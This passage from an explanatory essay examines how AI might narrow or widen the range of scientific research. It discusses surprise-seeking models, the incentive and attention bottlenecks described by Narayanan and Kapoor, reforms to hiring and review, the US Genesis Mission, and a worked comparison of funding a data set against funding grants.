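Evans's team also wants to use predictive models to find surprising results. If a model usually predicts well, scientists could look for an explanation when a result differs from its prediction. The University of Chicago summary calls for "AI systems tuned to surprise".

A standard way to measure surprise uses the probability p that the model gave to a result before anyone saw it:

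surprise = −log₂ p

A result with a probability of one half scores 1, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 scores about 10. Scientists would start with the highest-scoring results.

However, mistakes are surprising too. Suppose a model screens 10,000 results, of which 10 are real discoveries and 100 come from faulty instruments or mislabelled samples. If all 110 score equally high for surprise, only about 9% of them are real discoveries. At $20,000 per follow-up check, each discovery would cost $220,000 to find. That could be worth the money, but somebody would have to do 100 checks that uncover only errors, and scientists get little credit for those.

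A list of surprises could also crowd scientists into a new set of topics if every laboratory uses the same model and gets the same list. Evans seems aware of this danger. He told Brown that developers will have to build "curiosity, different perspectives and disagreement" into AI collaborators, and early attempts to train models for variety suggest that this is possible.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* raises a deeper problem with building AI to seek surprises. Maxwell's equations implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space, including the then-undetected low-frequency waves that later made radio possible. A system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted those measurements perfectly without ever suggesting radio. It would have had no surprises to report, because the discovery came from the untested consequences of a simpler theory.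 For now, the proposal is an idea with a plausible mechanism, since Hao and colleagues did not test a surprise-seeking system.

### Room for scientists who do not use AI

Evans told Brown that it would be "tragic" if science excluded people who do not use AI, because they work on a wider set of problems. He wants universities and governments to fund data collection and areas that AI cannot yet easily optimise. He did not describe a particular scheme.

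A funder that reserved money for scientists who do not use AI would have trouble identifying them, because daily use is already common and applicants could hide theirs. It would be easier to reserve money for questions where there is little data for AI to use, and let scientists choose their own tools.

There is little evidence that funding more non-AI research would widen the range of topics scientists study. Non-AI papers as a group cover a slightly wider range, but a non-AI grant can still support a very conventional project.

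The case against extra rewards for using AI is stronger. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) warns that uniform incentives to adopt AI may encourage scientists to associate themselves with it symbolically without really using it. It recommends supporting institutions with different strengths and tailoring training to each field's needs. Ending extra rewards would cost funders little, since it mostly means dropping any preference they have for AI.

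### The view that institutions are the obstacle

The neuroscientist and journalist Requarth argues in the essay *AI won't fix a broken system* that scientists were avoiding risk long before they had AI. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, approves about 19% of grant applications, so scientists always need another application ready and another paper to support it. Universities judge them by publications, grants and citations because these are easy to count. In a 2015 Pew survey, 69% of American scientists said that projects expected to produce quick results had too much influence on the direction of research.

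Requarth also draws on an interview with Mike Lauer, a former official at the US National Institutes of Health. US scientists spend roughly 45% of their time on administration, and grant applications have grown from four pages in the 1950s to over 100. Scientists are 45 on average when they receive their first major independent grant.

AI could write much of that paperwork, but if easier applications lead everyone to submit twice as many and the budget stays the same, the success rate falls from 19% to 9.5%. Each scientist then has to submit twice as many applications for the same chance of a grant.

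Requarth takes his main image from *Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They compare AI in science to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. They argue that the number of papers doubles about every 12 years, but progress has stayed constant or slowed.

Speeding up one part of a research project may do little to shorten the whole. Suppose a project takes 24 months, including six for analysis and writing. If AI makes those two steps ten times faster, the project still takes 18.6 months, a saving of less than a quarter. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists what takes up the remaining time: failed experiments, waiting lists for equipment, ethics approvals, data agreements between universities, hiring, visas and peer review.

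Attention is the most important bottleneck for the diversity of research. If a scientist can read 100 papers a year in a field that publishes 200, there is an even chance that they will read any given paper. If AI triples the field's output to 600, the chance falls to one in six, and the scientist will probably turn to famous authors on familiar subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor cite earlier work by Chu and Evans, who found that large numbers of new papers entrench the most cited ones. A scientist with an unusual idea then has more reason to put it aside. On this account, AI can narrow science just by increasing the number of papers, even when there is no shortage of data.

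Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slowing progress is weaker than their evidence of rising output. For example, the share of Nobel-winning discoveries that were less than 20 years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. This could mean great discoveries have become rarer or that committees take longer to recognise them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that every such measure is flawed.

One reader objected that their essay is about AI like the LLMs of July 2025, while AI companies' promises are about much more capable systems. The reader has turned out to be partly right, because AI has since solved long-standing problems in mathematics, which is progress and not just more papers.

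But Narayanan and Kapoor also give an example of how such progress could empty a field. The mathematician William Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers. Mathematicians then advised one another to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying the subject. Thurston thought that many interesting questions remained, but the theorems that would have made a career had already been proved. AI could have the same effect on many fields at once. Evans similarly complained to Brown that AI tools are "completing" fields much faster than they create new ones.

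### Changes to hiring, funding and review

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect individual scientists to solve this, since most are following their incentives. They want the institutions that set those incentives to make changes.

One proposal is for hiring and promotion committees to count only papers that are hard to automate, such as those with new theories. AI may force committees to stop relying on publication counts, which mean little once some researchers co-author nearly 100 papers a year. The obstacle is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. If committees reward new theories, scientists will present ordinary findings as new theories. Committees also have to decide within a few years, but it can take decades to see which work mattered.

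The proposal has two further weaknesses. The tasks that are hard to automate change from year to year, so a young scientist could train for work that AI already does by the time they apply for jobs. Neglected fields also often need people to collect basic observations, and a rule that rewards only theory would give them no credit for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that funders spend more on research on science itself, which now gets a fraction of a percent of science funding. They see no need for more incentives to adopt AI. They also want funders, universities and journals to reward training, synthesis and the detection of errors. For example, reviewers seldom examine the code behind a paper, and AI tools could help them check it. Such checks would slow some papers down, but they would also make it less rewarding to publish many quick, similar studies.

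Developers usually evaluate AI tools by asking whether they save time. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have them ask whether a tool improves the user's understanding, and whether it would push a whole community towards papers that are already famous. The last question addresses narrowing directly, and a developer could easily answer part of it by giving the tool to many scientists and comparing the papers it recommends to each.

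*Breaking the gatekeepers* proposes a different reform of review, in which AI would help assess grant applications by looking for promise and unorthodox ideas, whereas human reviewers look for reasons to reject. The LLMs that Bao and colleagues tested would do this poorly, because they rated nearly every hypothesis moderately good. Applicants also use LLMs, and this could make their proposals more like the typical work funders already support, according to *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026). Human and AI reviewers would then have fewer unusual proposals to find.

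*Embedding or bridging?* found that funders cannot count on getting newer questions by paying for more mixed teams. Teams that cross organisational boundaries may draw on more varied knowledge without choosing more novel problems. The study recommends that evaluators judge novelty separately from citations and journal prestige. This would at least keep them from mistaking a highly cited paper on a familiar problem for a new direction.

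### What funders and policy bodies have done

In "Charting a Course for AI in Science" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, spring 2026), Catherine Aiken, Steph Batalis and Greg Tananbaum called for regular forums to guide the use of AI in research. The magazine published replies that summer under the title "AI Slop Risks Future Discovery", most of them about errors, public trust and AI-generated text. The replies mention two rules already in force. The National Institutes of Health will not consider applications with sections substantially developed by AI, and arXiv bans authors for a year if they post unchecked AI-generated content. Both rules could reduce careless submissions, but neither affects which subjects scientists choose.

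In the reply most relevant to incentives, a scientist at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, proposes that institutions stop measuring productivity by papers and give credit for data, software and replications, with particular weight on how often others reuse them. This would reward the people who collect data, unlike a rule that favours theory. But reuse depends on the size of the field. If one laboratory in ten uses a new data set, it will have 50 users in a field of 500 laboratories and one in a field of ten. Unless evaluators adjust for this, they will favour data sets in large fields. None of the replies proposes a way to protect the diversity of topics.

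The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026), a policy playbook from October, draws on discussions with 47 participants from seven countries. Its three chapters cover infrastructure, data governance, and trust in science. The editors note that universities must decide how to divide limited AI resources among researchers and fields, which directly affects the diversity of research. They do not list topic diversity among the main questions participants debated.

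The largest US programme is the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to connect supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents. According to McKenzie (2025), it has the goal of making US research and engineering twice as productive and influential within ten years. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, puts it at $5 billion, with contributions from several agencies.

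President Trump's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), has no provision for research diversity and sets nothing aside for neglected questions or work without AI. It requires a list of at least 20 national challenges in areas such as biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and directs participating agencies to research them using the new platform. Officials review the list every year against progress, national needs and the administration's priorities. The energy secretary's annual report must include scientific advances, publications and prototypes, but it doesn't have to assess whether research has become broader or narrower.

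Genesis could still widen some fields. The RNA database is the kind of project Evans's team recommends, and a requirement to report on the range of topics would be easy to add. But the programme also strengthens the career rewards for using AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) announced fellowships to build a scientific workforce ready to use advanced AI. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, who leads the programme, has disputed reports that his office is diverting funds from other research to Genesis.

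### A new data set or research without AI

A funder with $10 million for a neglected field could buy a large new data set or give 20 laboratories $100,000 a year each for five years to do research there without AI. The better choice depends on why scientists avoid the field.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory using AI publishes three papers a year in a crowded field but only one in a neglected field, where AI has no data to work on. A data set for the neglected field would raise its output there to four papers a year, because many easy questions are still open.

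If scarce data is the only problem, scientists go wherever they can get the most done. The data set makes the neglected field more attractive (four papers against three), so ten laboratories move in and stay for ten years. With the grants, the 20 laboratories work in the field for five years and then leave.

Now suppose the problem is career rewards, and universities judge scientists by total citations. A paper gets ten citations in the crowded field but four in the neglected one, where there are fewer people to cite it. Even with the data set, a laboratory in the neglected field publishes four papers a year and earns 16 citations, while one in the crowded field publishes three and earns 30. No laboratory moves, so the data set goes unused. The grants still work while they last, because winning a grant also helps a career.

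| Papers in the neglected field | Scarce data is the cause | Career rewards are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| New data set | 10 labs × 10 years × 4 = 400 | 0 |
| Grants for research without AI | 20 labs × 5 years × 1 = 100 | 20 labs × 5 years × 1 = 100 |

The grants are the safer choice, and the data set could achieve much more. If q is the probability that scarce data is the cause, the data set is the better bet when

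q × 400 > 100, so q > 25%

If half of the papers written from the data set merely repeat one another, the data set produces 200 useful papers and q has to exceed 50%.

If career rewards are the cause, neither option has a lasting effect, but a change in hiring could. Suppose universities compare each paper's citations with the average for its field, so that an average paper counts the same in every field. In this example, a laboratory has a reason to move to the neglected field only if the data set is available. With the data set, it would score 4 there, compared with 3 if it stayed where it was. Without the data set, it would score only 1 there.

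The evidence suggests a mixture of causes. AlphaFold redirected some research without any change in career rewards, so it is hard to justify a probability below a quarter that data matter. On these figures, the data set is the better option to fund first. It should cover the whole field to avoid a streetlight effect. The funder can also partly combine the two options, because collecting the first data in a neglected field often takes fieldwork and laboratory work that AI cannot do.

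### The risk of choosing the wrong topics

These proposals all assume that a funder can tell which neglected fields deserve attention. Jeannot (2026), of the French research institute Inria, casts doubt on this in *The Industrialization of Research*, pointing out that nobody planned the discovery of penicillin, prions or the cosmic microwave background. Such findings came from thousands of researchers following their own curiosity, often while studying what looked like the wrong question.

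He fears that Genesis will replace this variety with the priorities of a few politicians and companies. His main example is climate science, which is not among the six areas the order names. He says the programme leaves it out for political reasons. He expects research outside the programme's agenda to become slower, less visible and harder to fund, and he thinks the infrastructure will outlast the administration that designed it.

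His list of unplanned discoveries includes only successes, and a fair test would also count the unplanned projects that failed. But his argument applies to well-meant attempts to diversify research as much as to Genesis. A committee that picks neglected topics is still a small group choosing for everyone else, and its mistakes affect all the money it controls. Letting AI choose would not remove the problem. *AI, agentic models and lab automation for scientific discovery* warns that a system that allocated funds purely by expected information might undervalue exploratory research.

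Leaving scientists' choice of topics alone is not neutral either, because hiring committees and existing programmes already influence it. Companies also influence it, and they supply more computing credits as public funding shrinks, according to *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026).

A funder can limit the damage from a wrong choice by spreading its bets. Suppose three of 20 neglected fields would repay investment. A funder that picks one at random has a 15% chance of success, and experts who are twice as good as chance have a 30% chance. If the funder instead picks five fields at random, the chance that at least one is worthwhile is

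1 − (17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17 × 13/16) = 60%

Five random choices therefore beat one expert choice. But each field gets only a fifth of the money, and $2 million may not be enough for a useful data set.
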